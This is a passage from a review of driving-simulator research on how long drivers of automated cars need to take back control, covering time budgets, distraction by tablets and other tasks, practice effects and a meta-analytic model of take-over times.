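The result for 5 s is uncertain, because a group of nine would get through without a failure about 13% of the time even if one driver in five would really fail with that budget. The steering data support the result, however. Drivers with 2 s moved the wheel far more than the others, while those with 5 and 8 s did not differ significantly.

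Drivers rated comfort 3.2 on a ten-point scale with 2 s of lead time, 5.2 with 5 s and 8.7 with 8 s. However, they did not like the car any better with 8 s than with 5 s, and some were confused about why it had handed over, because they could not yet see the roadworks. An early request may therefore need to include a reason.

Mok and colleagues, from the same laboratory, ran a further experiment with distracted drivers. Sanghavi, Jeon and colleagues report in *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-Automated Vehicles* that 2 s was again too little for these drivers to regain control and 5 s was enough. This suggests that the finding doesn't depend on drivers watching the road, although drivers who have been watching should need less time.

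Sanghavi and colleagues tested 3, 5, 7 and 9 s on 24 drivers, who played a number puzzle while the car drove at 110 km/h through fog. Two of the three lanes were blocked each time, so drivers had to change lanes. Almost all of the 288 take-overs succeeded, even with 3 s. Drivers took about 1.3 s to respond with a 3 s budget and 2.3 s with 7 s, but hardly any longer with 9 s. They braked hardest with 3 s, less hard with 5 s, and less again with 7 s, but did not brake significantly less hard with 9 s than with 7 s.

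About two thirds of drivers' first reactions were braking, whatever the time budget. This suggests that a shortage of time, which Gold and colleagues give as the reason drivers brake, is not the whole explanation, since braking should otherwise have become less common as the budget rose from 3 to 9 s. Slowing down is also sensible in thick fog, however much time drivers have.

### The experiments side by side

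The table gives results in the order of the budgets. The Michigan and Sanghavi averages combine the published figures for separate conditions.

| Experiment | Budgets | Speed | Other task | Take-over time | Driving with a longer budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 4, 7 s | 56 km/h | Memory game | 2.25, 2.29 s | Peak acceleration 25% lower, minimum time to collision 1.7 s longer |
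| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 s | 97 km/h | Spot the difference | 1.75, 1.79 s | Peak acceleration 5% lower |
| Clark | 4.5, 7.5 s to handover | 72 km/h | Free choice | 2.07, 1.91 s (hand or foot on controls) | Softer braking, but less steady in the lane |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 s | 110 km/h | – | 2.28, 2.80 s | – |
| *Assessing the Effects of Modalities of Takeover Request, Lead Time* | 5, 7 s | 100 km/h | Video on a phone | 1.55, 1.80 s (hand on wheel) | Slower lane change, lower risk only with a text warning |
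| Stanford, 2015 | 2, 5, 8 s | 72 km/h | None | – | 3 of 9 failed with 2 s, none with 5 or 8 s |
| Sanghavi and colleagues | 3, 5, 7, 9 s | 110 km/h | Number puzzle | 1.27, 1.81, 2.26, 2.34 s | Gentler braking up to 7 s |

The take-over times are not strictly comparable, because the researchers stopped timing at different points. Du and colleagues stopped at a pedal movement of only 1%, instead of the usual 10%. Clark and the Tongji researchers stopped when drivers touched the controls, even if they had not yet used them.

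Review tables can hide such differences. Liang and colleagues list Clark's 2.07 and 1.91 s among times to a first conscious input, although a hand resting on the wheel was enough to end the timing in Clark's study. They also give a speed of 130 km/h for a 2020 comparison of 4 and 7 s by Du's team, but the speed limit in that Michigan experiment was 35 mph. The figure may belong to another of the team's papers.

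### Why reaction time shifts in some experiments and not others

The experiments can be compared by dividing the delay in drivers' responses by the number of extra seconds of lead time. In *Take over!*, drivers responded about 0.4 s later for each extra second. The delay per extra second was about 0.25 s in the fog experiment, between lead times of 3 and 7 s, and 0.13 s in the experiments by Dogan and colleagues and at Tongji. It was about 0.01 s in the experiments by Huang and Pitts and by Du and colleagues. Four features of the experiments probably account for much of this variation.

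The take-over request usually sounds the same whether the budget is 4 or 7 s, so drivers have to judge the time available from the road. In the fog experiment, they could see about 100 m ahead, or 3.3 s of driving. If the budget started with the sound, an obstacle 3 s away was visible immediately, while obstacles 5, 7 and 9 s away stayed hidden for another 1.7, 3.7 and 5.7 s. Drivers with 7 or 9 s responded after about 2.3 s, so most of them acted before they could see the obstacle, which would explain why the two groups were equally fast.

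Du and colleagues offer a related explanation for their result, that the students may have reacted by reflex because all eight situations looked urgent. But the researchers did not ask how urgent the situations seemed. The students did feel readier with 7 s when they rated each take-over afterwards, so they noticed the difference at some point, though perhaps only after they had responded.

If the car stops steering at the moment of the request, drivers have to take the wheel quickly even if the obstacle is far away. This was the case at Michigan, where several of the requests came on curves. A car that keeps steering until the budget runs out lets drivers look around first. But the timing of the switch-off cannot be decisive, because the automation also switched off at once in the fog experiment, where the delay was large. Perhaps switching off matters mainly on bends, since a car on a straight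 motorway will stay roughly in its lane for a few seconds without help.

**Instructions to drivers.** Du and colleagues told their students to take over immediately, which gave the students little reason to wait with either budget. Damböck and colleagues had asked for comfortable take-overs, which invites drivers to use the time. Huang and Pitts did more than tell drivers to be quick. Their signal also indicated which lane to choose, which removed much of the decision that might otherwise have taken longer with 7 s.

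**Practice**

Drivers in *Take over!* met one emergency, whereas those tested by Huang and Pitts practised for ten minutes with every signal and both time budgets, and then took over 28 times. With that much repetition, they may have begun to respond to the signal by routine.

Repetition can also slow responses. Sanghavi and colleagues tested each budget in a separate drive with three take-overs, so drivers could have learned how long they had by the second take-over. A driver who has just had 9 s can take longer to respond the next time. Huang and Pitts mixed their budgets within each drive, which made the next budget harder to predict.

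None of the experiments changed one of these features while keeping the others the same, so the effect of each is uncertain. The explanations also overlap, since a student who has practised, has been told to act at once and is in a car that has stopped steering has three reasons to respond quickly.

The practised drivers' reaction times are the least useful for choosing a time budget. These drivers averaged 1.75 s after taking over 28 times in little more than an hour. That average is probably too optimistic for the owner of a Level 3 car, who may go months without an urgent request and will not know in advance which lane is free.

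## Why drivers respond later when they have more time

When the car gives drivers more time to take over, they respond later, by between almost nothing and about 0.4 s for each extra second of notice, depending on the experiment. Pooling many experiments gives a steadier estimate and makes it easier to study what causes the delay.

### What the pooled studies show

Zhang and colleagues searched for journal articles, conference papers and theses up to December 2018. They pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, giving 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. That mean combines emergencies with unhurried handovers, so it does not predict how long drivers take in any one situation.

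The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compared a shorter budget with a longer one and kept everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference in average take-over time within each experiment, then averaged these differences and found that drivers took over 1.35 s later with the longer budget. Because only the budget changed, it very probably caused the delay. But the experiments compared different pairs of budgets and all counted equally in the average, so the 1.35 s does not correspond to a fixed increase in the budget.

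McDonald and colleagues fitted a straight line to average take-over times from studies with budgets between 3 and 30 s, and found that take-over time rose by 0.27 s for each extra second of budget. At that rate, drivers given five more seconds of warning would respond 1.35 s later but have 3.65 s more for the manoeuvre, which is why a longer budget can still help.

Zhang and colleagues also correlated budget with take-over time across studies. For the 240 conditions in which the budget ended in a collision, the correlation was 0.53, so differences in budget account for about 28% of the variation in take-over time. For the 160 conditions that ended at some other limit, such as missing lane markings, the correlation was 0.73. This second correlation fell to 0.31 when they used ranks instead of seconds, which suggests that much of it came from a few very long budgets with very slow responses.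 In one experiment with a long budget, drivers had a 60 s countdown and took over after 19.8 s on average.

Correlations across studies can also mislead because experiments with longer budgets differ in other ways. For example, they more often simulated Level 3 cars, whose drivers usually had another task. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that estimates the effects of several features at once and accounts for some studies having faster take-over times than others. It predicts the natural logarithm of the take-over time as a sum of terms, one for each feature.

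Their baseline is a Level 3 car that sounds an alarm while the driver is doing a visual task with free hands. The situation is highly urgent, and the driver doesn't have to consider other traffic:

ln(take-over time) = 1.0620 (starting value) + 0.2850 (Level 3) − 0.2129 (sound) + 0.0975 (visual task) − 0.4658 (high urgency) = 0.7658

take-over time = e^0.7658 = 2.15 s

Changing only the urgency term gives the other predictions:

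| Urgency | Urgency term | Sum of all terms | Predicted take-over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −0.4658 | 0.7658 | 2.15 s |
| Medium | −0.2193 | 1.0123 | 2.75 s |
| Low | 0 | 1.2316 | 3.43 s |

The model adds its terms on a logarithmic scale, so each term multiplies the response time. In the model, drivers take 1.59 times as long to respond under low urgency as under high urgency, whatever the other features are. If drivers in a harder situation needed 4 s under high urgency, the model would predict about 6.4 s under low urgency.

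The urgency categories are broad, however. High urgency covers every budget up to 8 s, so the model treats 5 s and 7 s the same. It also covers any experiment in which researchers told drivers to react as quickly as possible, so part of the difference between 2.15 and 3.43 s may come from the instructions rather than the time budget.

Missing data can also make responses to short budgets look faster than they are, because a very slow driver may crash before responding and leave no take-over time to record. This bias matters most for budgets of 2 or 3 s. It explains little of the delay in *Take over!*, where drivers with a 5 s budget responded after 2.10 s on average, well before the limit.

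### Able to respond, but with no reason to hurry

Zhang and colleagues explain the delay with an idea from research on ordinary braking. In a review published in 2000, Summala distinguished drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so, and noted that "it is not always necessary to react as soon as possible". A driver with time to spare can check the mirrors, adjust the seat and assess the situation before touching the controls. Take-over time is then partly a choice, so a slow response is not necessarily the fastest the driver could manage.

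Summala was criticising the use of fixed reaction times. An earlier review by Green had given 1.5 s as typical for braking when something surprising happens. Summala pointed to evidence that surprised drivers brake within about 1 s if the danger is close enough, as Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) recount in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*

Markkula and colleagues examined recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. Drivers typically started braking less than a second after the situation reached a certain level of urgency, and faster when it was more urgent. Drivers who seemed slow to react to a brake light were often reacting quickly to a danger that developed later.

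Findings on age indirectly support Summala's distinction. Older people have slower simple reactions, so they should take over later if physical ability determined when drivers respond. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although six experiments compared groups with very different average ages, such as 23 and 67. Older drivers may be more cautious and respond promptly even when they don't have to. But they may also become less absorbed in the other task, which would also speed up their response.

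### Other explanations for the delay

Drivers with more time might also respond later because they notice the request later, the alarm is weaker, or they first finish what they were doing. The order of events in a take-over helps test these explanations, since each predicts a delay at a different stage.

In *Take over!*, drivers given more time responded 0.79 s later but first looked at the road only 0.2 s later, so slower noticing of the request can account for about a quarter of the delay.

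Finishing the other task should delay drivers' hand movements, but these added only another 0.1 s. Liang and colleagues also cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, perhaps because these movements are close to reflexes.

Drivers spend the remaining 0.5 s or so deciding what to do, or waiting before doing it. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a driver holding the wheel may still be thinking about the search task, which would not be visible in their eye or hand movements.

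A weaker alarm cannot explain the difference in *Take over!*, because both groups received the same tone and icon. It could explain part of the pooled result, since designers may choose gentler alerts for requests that leave plenty of time. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a request included a sound but not its loudness, because papers rarely reported it. Leaving out the sound raises the baseline prediction from 2.15 to 2.66 s.

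Manual drivers also respond later when they have more time, even though their hands are already on the wheel and they get no take-over request. McDonald and colleagues cite Markkula and colleagues as showing that, in rear-end emergencies, manual drivers respond 0.2 to 0.3 s later for each extra second available. McDonald and colleagues found almost the same delay, 0.27 s, for take-overs. The delay therefore doesn't depend on alarms or tablets, though they can add to it.

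Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, suggest that drivers in *Take over!* may have spent the extra time partly waiting for the obstacle to look close. An object on a collision course appears to grow, slowly at first and then quickly, an effect called looming. Drivers can judge urgency from this growth without calculating distance or speed. The strength of looming is roughly one divided by the time to collision, so an obstacle 5 s away has a value of 0.2 per second. In real emergencies, most drivers reacted within a second of looming reaching about that value.

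This explanation fits the results of *Take over!* surprisingly well. For drivers with 5 s, the crash was already at the threshold when it came into view, so only the time needed to look up and take hold of the wheel delayed their response. Drivers with 7 s reached the threshold two seconds later. If they responded within a second of that, their first input should have come between 2 and 3 s after the request, and the average was 2.89 s.

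However, looming, the growth of an obstacle in the driver's view, cannot be the only cue. The drivers tested by Huang and Pitts responded after 1.79 s with a 7 s budget, when the obstacle was still more than 5 s away. They had practised, and the signal indicated which lane to choose, so they had no need to wait. Drivers also tend to respond later with longer budgets when approaching the end of an automated zone, where there is no obstacle.

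Whether drivers assess the road or simply wait matters for choosing a budget. Checking the next lane makes the manoeuvre safer, but waiting until an obstacle looks close uses up the buffer without any benefit. In *Take over!*, drivers with 7 s checked their mirrors more often, which suggests that they used at least some of the time to look around. But that evidence comes from only a few drivers, and the timing of their first input is consistent with both explanations.

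### Requests without a deadline

If drivers respond later because they have no reason to hurry, removing the deadline should slow them further. Eriksson and Stanton studied take-overs without a deadline in 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), describes the experiment in detail.

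The drivers sat in a fixed-base simulator while the car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a motorway with moderate traffic. In one drive they watched the road, and in another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 s, an icon and a recorded voice prompted them either to resume control or to switch the automation back on. Nothing blocked the road, and the car would have kept driving if they had ignored the prompt. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt safe.

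| Request | Median response | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume control after watching the road | 4.57 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Resume control after reading | 6.06 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |
| Switch automation on, drive without reading | 4.20 s | 2.82 s | 23.88 s |
| Switch automation on, drive with reading | 4.41 s | 2.93 s | 23.22 s |

Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier papers, most of them about urgent situations, and found a median take-over time of 2.47 s. Drivers in their own study took about two seconds longer, even when they were not reading a magazine. Both the shortest and the longest response came from drivers who had been watching the road, so reading does not explain the slowest one.

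The comparison with earlier papers is weaker than it looks, because Eriksson and Stanton's drivers resumed control by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console, while most of the earlier experiments timed steering or braking. Reaching for a screen takes time that an ordinary take-over doesn't require. The study also did not test the same drivers with a deadline, so the two-second gap reflects both the lack of urgency and the different way of responding.

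Drivers took a median of 4.20 s to switch the automation on, with their hands already on the wheel and no need to regain control. They took nearly as long, 4.57 s, to resume driving after watching the road. Most of the 4.57 s therefore probably reflects how quickly people answer a request that can wait, rather than difficulty in returning to driving.

Motivation is only part of the explanation, though. When drivers had been reading a magazine, they rated the time pressure nearly three times as high, but their median take-over time was 1.5 s longer, partly because they had to put the magazine down.

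The University of Southampton (2017), in *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, used the results to argue for longer warnings in ordinary situations. Eriksson argued that a lead of 7 s, taken from studies of emergencies, could cause a stressed driver to swerve or brake harshly when there is no hazard to avoid. Stanton urged designers to accommodate the full range of response times rather than the average. Both points are reasonable for a planned motorway exit.

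The experiment did not test a 7 s lead, so it cannot show that one causes swerving. A driver who takes 25.75 s, the longest response, when nothing is at stake may respond in 3 s when a lane is blocked, so this result does not mean that a car must always give 26 s of warning. The range shows how long drivers choose to take, and designers need separate evidence on how long the slowest drivers take when they have to hurry.

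### The effect of practice

In the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers responded about 1 s faster the second time they took over than the first. This is nearly as large as the 1.35 s delay that came with a longer budget. Drivers who could anticipate the request, for instance because it came at regular intervals, were about 0.5 s faster, although that estimate comes from five studies or fewer.

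Practice affects much of the evidence on take-over times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in several conditions, usually taking over more than once. The overall mean of 2.72 s therefore probably underestimates how long drivers need for a first take-over on a real road. Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to resume control about a dozen times per drive, at intervals of less than a minute, and still recorded slow responses. Their drivers knew what to do and roughly when the request would come, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the delay.

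Practice can also change how urgent a later request seems. Eriksson describes an experiment by Payre and colleagues that gave drivers two requests with 30 s of notice and one with 2 s. Drivers took 8.7 s to respond to one of the 30 s requests and 6.8 s to the other, which came after the 2 s request. That emergency may have made them treat the next request as urgent.

Experience also improves the manoeuvre. Louw and colleagues had 75 drivers face two emergencies in which the vehicle ahead braked hard. All the crashes happened in the first emergency. A few drivers still reacted late in the second but avoided a collision, probably because they now knew to steer. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting more effort into training drivers to take over and less into designing new alarms, since the type of alarm made relatively little difference once it included sound or vibration.

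### Why a fast response is not always a safe one

Comparing take-over times across different time budgets is misleading because drivers tend to respond fastest when they have the least time. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short take-over time can be a sign of danger.

*PADA-AD Test* reports two experiments with a standardised take-over test, in which drivers reacted faster and more forcefully when the developers cut the budget from 8 to 5.5 s. They used different participants for the two budgets and also changed the speed of the traffic behind, so the budget may not be the only cause.

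*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* also links greater urgency to faster reactions and harsher control. But in the more urgent situations, drivers took longer to complete the whole take-over, including the time they needed to recover stable driving.

Louw and colleagues tested whether a fast take-over protects against a crash. Before each emergency, they gave five groups of 15 drivers different amounts of information about the road, from a clear view to a screen covered in thick grey fog. The screen then cleared and an alert prompted the drivers to check the road. Three seconds later, the vehicle ahead braked at 5 m/s², and a driver who did nothing would have hit it three seconds after that.

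Drivers with a clear view switched off the automation after 3.70 s on average, and those who had seen only thick fog did so after 4.53 s. But both groups began to avoid the collision at about the same time, after 4.95 s and 5.10 s respectively. Slow take-overs did not predict crashes. The drivers who crashed had started to act when the collision was less than about 3.3 s away, and had braked rather than steered.

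This is good evidence that taking control and starting a manoeuvre are separate steps, but the study's design makes the gap between them longer than usual. Drivers who took over in the first three seconds had nothing to avoid yet. If the obstacle is already in view when the request comes, the gap should be shorter, and a slow take-over should matter more.

Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of take-over times rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions with slower average responses usually have more very slow ones too. But they caution against using their results to set a safe time budget, because crashes may come from rare, extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

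They also argue that a low average take-over time should not necessarily be a design target, and recommend longer-range sensors or warnings sent from other vehicles. A car maker could make drivers respond faster by issuing the request later, but this would leave them less time to avoid the hazard.

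## What the driver's other task changes

A driver who is reading when the take-over request sounds has the same time budget as one who is watching the road, but can use less of it. The driver has to put the book down and look up, and may still be thinking about the story after taking the wheel.

### How much each kind of task delays the driver

Zhang and colleagues estimated the delays by comparing conditions within each experiment, as they did for the effect of the time budget. Using a handheld device delayed take-over by 1.33 s on average. A longer time budget delays drivers by almost exactly the same amount, but it also gives them more time to respond. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 s. Listening, mental work and tapping on a fixed screen had no clear effect on take-over time.

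Their statistical model gives a smaller figure for handheld devices. It multiplies the take-over time by 1.26, which adds 0.56 s in the urgent baseline situation, from 2.15 to 2.71 s. Under low urgency the same factor adds 0.89 s, still well short of 1.33 s. The rest of the gap probably comes from the data, because each direct comparison rests on 4 to 17 studies while the model uses all 520 averages. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the delay, between 0.5 and 1.5 s.

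### Putting a tablet down

In the 2015 study by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers only had to let go of a knob when they took over. For a study published in 2017, the team gave 79 drivers a text to read on a tablet, either handheld or mounted in the car. Another 16 drivers had no task. Each driver took over twice, once to steer when a gust of wind pushed the car sideways and once to brake when a vehicle cut in ahead and slowed down.

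| Average | No task | Mounted tablet | Handheld tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust: hands on the wheel | 1.17 s | 1.48 s | 2.19 s |
| Gust: first steering input | 1.98 s | 2.25 s | 2.80 s |
| Gust: furthest from lane centre | 0.83 m | 0.97 m | 1.37 m |
| Vehicle cutting in: first braking input | 2.83 s | 2.91 s | 3.13 s |
| Vehicle cutting in: smallest gap | 11.1 m | 11.0 m | 8.5 m |

Drivers holding the tablet steered 0.55 s later than those with a mounted one. A tablet does not get in the way of the feet, and these drivers braked only 0.22 s later, a difference that could be chance.

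Drivers holding a tablet also looked at the road later, even though their eyes were free to move, because some of them put the tablet away first. In the video recordings of the gust, 12 of the 39 did this before anything else. They first looked at the road after 2.04 s and steered after 3.43 s. The 23 who put the tablet aside while taking over looked up after 0.92 s, as quickly as drivers with a mounted tablet, and steered after 2.54 s. The drivers who put it away first drifted 1.83 m from the lane centre on average. In a lane 3.75 m wide, that puts the middle of the car almost on the lane marking.

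Most other experiments support this result, although the much smaller *Take over!* does not. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, review a study on real roads in which drivers took 3.5 s to switch off the automation when playing Tetris on a mounted screen, 5.0 s when reading a printed magazine, and 5.1 s when they had turned round to search a bag on the back seat. In a simulator experiment in the same review, drivers with their hands in a bag took over about 0.7 s later when they had to change lanes, but no later when they had to stop.

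Zhang and colleagues conclude that car makers should not allow handheld tasks if a take-over can be urgent, and suggest a mounted or head-up display instead.

### Eyes on a screen

Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt (2018), in *Effects of Non-Driving Related Task Modalities on Takeover Performance*, kept the task the same and changed only how drivers received and responded to it. Their 30 drivers each faced five critical take-overs. Reading and typing impaired the take-over most, especially on a handheld device. Drivers who listened and spoke did about as well as those without a task. According to Jarosch and colleagues, drivers' hands reached the wheel after 1.78 s with the handheld device and 1.33 s with the mounted one, but overall take-over time did not differ significantly.

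A task can also affect how well people drive without making them much slower to take over. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) had 68 drivers write an email, read the news or watch a video on a screen in the centre console, while 11 others had no task. On a curve, the lane markings faded and the car gave them 4 s to take over. A gust of wind then blew for 10 s.

All four groups touched the wheel at about the same time, and the time at which the automation switched off did not differ significantly. During the gust, however, drivers who had been reading or watching a video were on average 0.28 and 0.29 m from the lane centre, compared with 0.20 m for those without a task. The extra eight or nine centimetres is not dangerous in itself. But because these drivers had their hands on the wheel just as early, Zeeb and colleagues infer that they had understood the situation less well, though the experiment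 did not measure understanding directly.

The finding that timing hardly changed is less certain. Of the drivers, 37% let the 4 s run out, and the automation then switched off at the same moment for all of them, which hides any difference between them. Among drivers who acted in time, those watching a video took 3.02 s and those without a task took 1.86 s. With 11 drivers in the comparison group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

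Drivers also misjudged how much a task affected them. They rated writing an email as the most distracting task, at 15.8 out of 20, and the video as the least, at 10.1. Yet drivers writing an email did not differ significantly from drivers without a task on any measure. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that writing an email has natural pauses, while a video holds attention continuously.

The last take-over in that drive was at roadworks, and the car had slowed down about a kilometre beforehand. Of the drivers without a task, 36% took over before the car asked them to, compared with 5% of those watching a video and none of those reading. A driver looking at the road gets warnings that the time budget does not include, which a driver absorbed in a screen misses.

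A driver busy with another task can miss a take-over request that is only a light. Naujoks, Mai and Neukum tested 16 distracted drivers in a moving simulator for *The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving*, cited by Jarosch and colleagues. The slowest 5% of responses took more than 20.1 s when the request was only visual and more than 5.6 s when it also had a sound. With so few drivers, the exact values mean little, but a 7 s budget could not cover a delay of around 20 s.

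Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, had 18 drivers listen to music, watch entertainment videos or summarise the news aloud, on a simulated motorway and in a city. They report the longest take-over delays after the news task, but the evidence is weak. Only 12 or 13 drivers gave usable data for each comparison. If the tasks had the same effect, a difference as large as the one between music and news would still arise by chance about one time in ten. In the city, drivers were slightly slower after the video than after the news. City driving slowed drivers more clearly than any change of task did.

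Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, gave drivers 5 s of notice and compared two tasks: watching a video and answering questions, and reading news and sending messages. Eye movements before the request differed between the tasks, but reaction times did not (p = 0.659). Both tasks occupied the eyes, and the study had no condition without a task, so the result does not show that using a screen has no effect on reaction time. The study also timed drivers until they pressed a "takeover" button, not until they made a manoeuvre.

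### A mind still on the task

Mental load is hard to separate from looking away from the road because most demanding tasks involve both. Zeeb and colleagues tried in 2017 by asking each driver to read one text normally and to find spelling mistakes in another. When drivers had to steer against the gust, they responded after 2.39 s if they had been reading and 2.66 s if they had been proofreading, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). When they had to brake for the vehicle cutting in, they took about 3 s with either task. Drivers without a task steered after 1.98 s, but they had also been free to watch the road, so their faster response cannot be attributed to lower mental load alone.

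Zeeb and colleagues offer two reasons why tasks affected steering more than braking. First, a vehicle cutting in is an obvious danger that needs little thought, whereas a driver has to work out what a gust is doing to the car. Second, busy drivers may brake by habit to gain time. In the gust, 36% of drivers holding a tablet braked as well as steered, compared with 6% of those without a task. This supports Gold and colleagues' idea that drivers brake when they are not ready to decide. But the experiment changed the manoeuvre and the kind of danger together, so it cannot show which mattered.

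Mental activity can even make drivers react faster. Gold and Bengler cite an experiment by Neubauer and colleagues in which drivers on the phone braked sooner after automated driving than those with no other task, perhaps because the call kept them alert.

Drivers can respond quickly after a listening task but still drive less steadily. In Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, 35 drivers aged under 35 and 35 aged over 65 had 4 s to avoid a stationary truck. Before some of the take-overs, they listened for a particular letter and pressed a button on the steering wheel, a task that left their eyes free and kept their hands near the wheel. After this task, the older drivers steered less steadily and drove more cautiously. Drivers who did better in tests of mental control, such as switching between two rules,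 tended to steer more steadily.

### Tired drivers and drivers with closed eyes

Zhang and colleagues found, from five or fewer studies, that drivers with their eyes closed took control 1.19 s later than alert drivers without a task. Their model predicts 1.95 s for an alert driver in an urgent situation, so a driver with closed eyes would need about 3.1 s. With a budget of 5 s, that driver would have 1.9 s left for the manoeuvre, compared with 3.1 s for the alert driver.

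A sleeping driver needs a longer time budget than one who is merely resting with closed eyes, and the 1.19 s is only a lower limit for the difference. The sleeping driver first has to wake up, and people who have just woken think and react more slowly for some minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. The driver also has no recent memory of the traffic. Sensors may not detect an unexpected obstacle early enough to give the extra seconds, so a Level 3 car would have to make sure that the driver stays awake.

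Boredom also slows drivers' reactions if it lasts long enough. Jarosch and colleagues describe two experiments in which drivers did either a dull monitoring task or a lively quiz. After 25 minutes there was no difference between the groups. After 50 minutes the bored drivers looked at the road 0.33 s later and braked 0.62 s later (2.33 s versus 1.71 s). Four bored drivers and two quiz drivers hit the obstacle, but these numbers are too small to compare. If car makers banned every other task, drivers could therefore react more slowly on long journeys.

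### Whether a longer lead cancels the effect

If a tablet costs the driver a second, it seems that a second of extra notice should make up for it. To test this, an experiment has to vary the lead time and the task together. Four experiments with budgets of up to 8 s did so:

| Experiment | Budgets | Tasks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandtner's team | 6, 8 s | Listening, copying sentences, or rearranging the letters of words while typing | Slowest after rearranging letters, with either budget, but the effect of the task was borderline |
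| Du and colleagues | 4, 7 s | Easier or harder memory game | Harder game did not change take-over time |
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 s | Same search task, handheld or on the console | No significant difference, so they pooled the two |
| Ito and colleagues | 5, 7 s | Weak or strong distraction | Everyone took over properly |

None of these experiments shows a longer lead cancelling the effect of a task. In the most direct test, by Wandtner's team and reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues, the ranking of the tasks was the same with leads of 6 and 8 s. In the other three, the task made no measurable difference, so they could not test whether a longer lead would cancel its effect. Wan and Wu also varied both task and lead time, with leads of up to a minute.

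Most of the evidence comes from experiments that could not test whether the effect of the driver's other task depends on lead time. Zeeb and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and the two teams from 2026 compared tasks without varying the lead time. Damböck and colleagues, Huang and Pitts, and Sanghavi and colleagues varied the lead time but gave all their drivers the same task.

Researchers also disagree about when another task delays the driver's response most. Zeeb and colleagues argue that the delay is visible only when the situation demands a fast response, because drivers with time to spare wait anyway. Jarosch and colleagues find larger delays in less critical situations and smaller ones when time is short, since everyone then has to hurry.

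Both findings may be right, but for different tasks. A handheld tablet delayed steering by 0.55 s in a sudden gust, while a magazine delayed drivers by 1.5 s on real roads, where nothing was urgent. People put an object down faster when they have to. A hands-free visual task delays drivers by only about 0.3 s, which is easy to miss when some drivers respond seconds later than others because they have time to.

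The model by Zhang and colleagues cannot settle this, because it assumes that a handheld device multiplies take-over time by the same factor at every level of urgency. It does show how a longer lead can help without shortening the delay. In an urgent situation, the model predicts a take-over time of 1.95 s for a driver with no visual task and 2.71 s for one reading on a handheld device. With a budget of 5 s, using the device reduces the take-over buffer by a quarter, from 3.05 to 2.29 s. With 8 s, the same loss of 0.76 s reduces the buffer by only an eighth, from 6.05 to 5.29 s.

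### Finishing the task first

This calculation assumes that drivers stop what they are doing when the request sounds. Another experiment by Wandtner's team, also described in the review by Jarosch and colleagues, suggests that they often don't. Drivers typed texts on a mounted tablet and earned money for each one they finished. The car asked them to take over 8 s before a sharp bend, when they had only a few characters left. They kept typing about 70% of the texts, taking over with one hand on the wheel, and steered less well as a result.

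The researchers designed the situation to tempt drivers to continue the other task, so 70% is not an estimate of what people would do on the road. But drivers may be tempted to finish a half-written message even without payment. A longer lead time makes it easier to give in, because they can finish typing and still reach the wheel before the bend.

Drivers sometimes wait for reasons other than finishing a task. In the 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, 56% of those watching a video let the 4 s run out, but so did 36% of those with no task. The video watchers had also looked up at the road as quickly as the other distracted drivers.

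One remedy is to lock the device when the take-over request sounds, so that its screen goes blank. Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt found that drivers whose device locked put their hands on the wheel sooner than drivers whose device stayed unlocked, but did not brake any sooner. Locking the device therefore seems to speed up the hand movement more than the decision about how to respond. It also works only on devices connected to the car.

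Drivers may also stop more readily when they chose the task themselves. Jarosch and colleagues cite Zeeb's doctoral thesis, in which drivers took over after 2.4 s when they had picked the task and after 3 s when the experimenters had set a task of the same type. Experimenters set the task in most studies, so those studies may overstate the delay.

In a doctoral thesis on Level 3 driving, Wiedemann recommends that the car display the distance left until the automation next ends, so that drivers can plan their tasks. If the car's map shows that the automated stretch ends in 3 km, the driver can leave a long email for later.

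## How long drivers need to understand the road and steer normally again

Drivers take much longer to understand the traffic than to make their first steering or braking input. When they make that input, they control the car but may not yet have checked a mirror, and they probably cannot judge how fast nearby cars are moving.

### From the first look to the first mirror check

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the steps of a takeover with 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a fixed-base simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. One group drove manually, one watched the road while the car drove, one read newspaper articles on a tablet and one played Tetris on it. Each driver faced five motorway situations. The automated car travelled at 120 km/h and kept steering and braking until the driver switched the automation off. If the driver did not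 do so within 10 s, the car stopped.

The researchers reported when 90% of the Tetris players had completed each step:

| Step | 90% of drivers had done it after |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at a wing mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 s |

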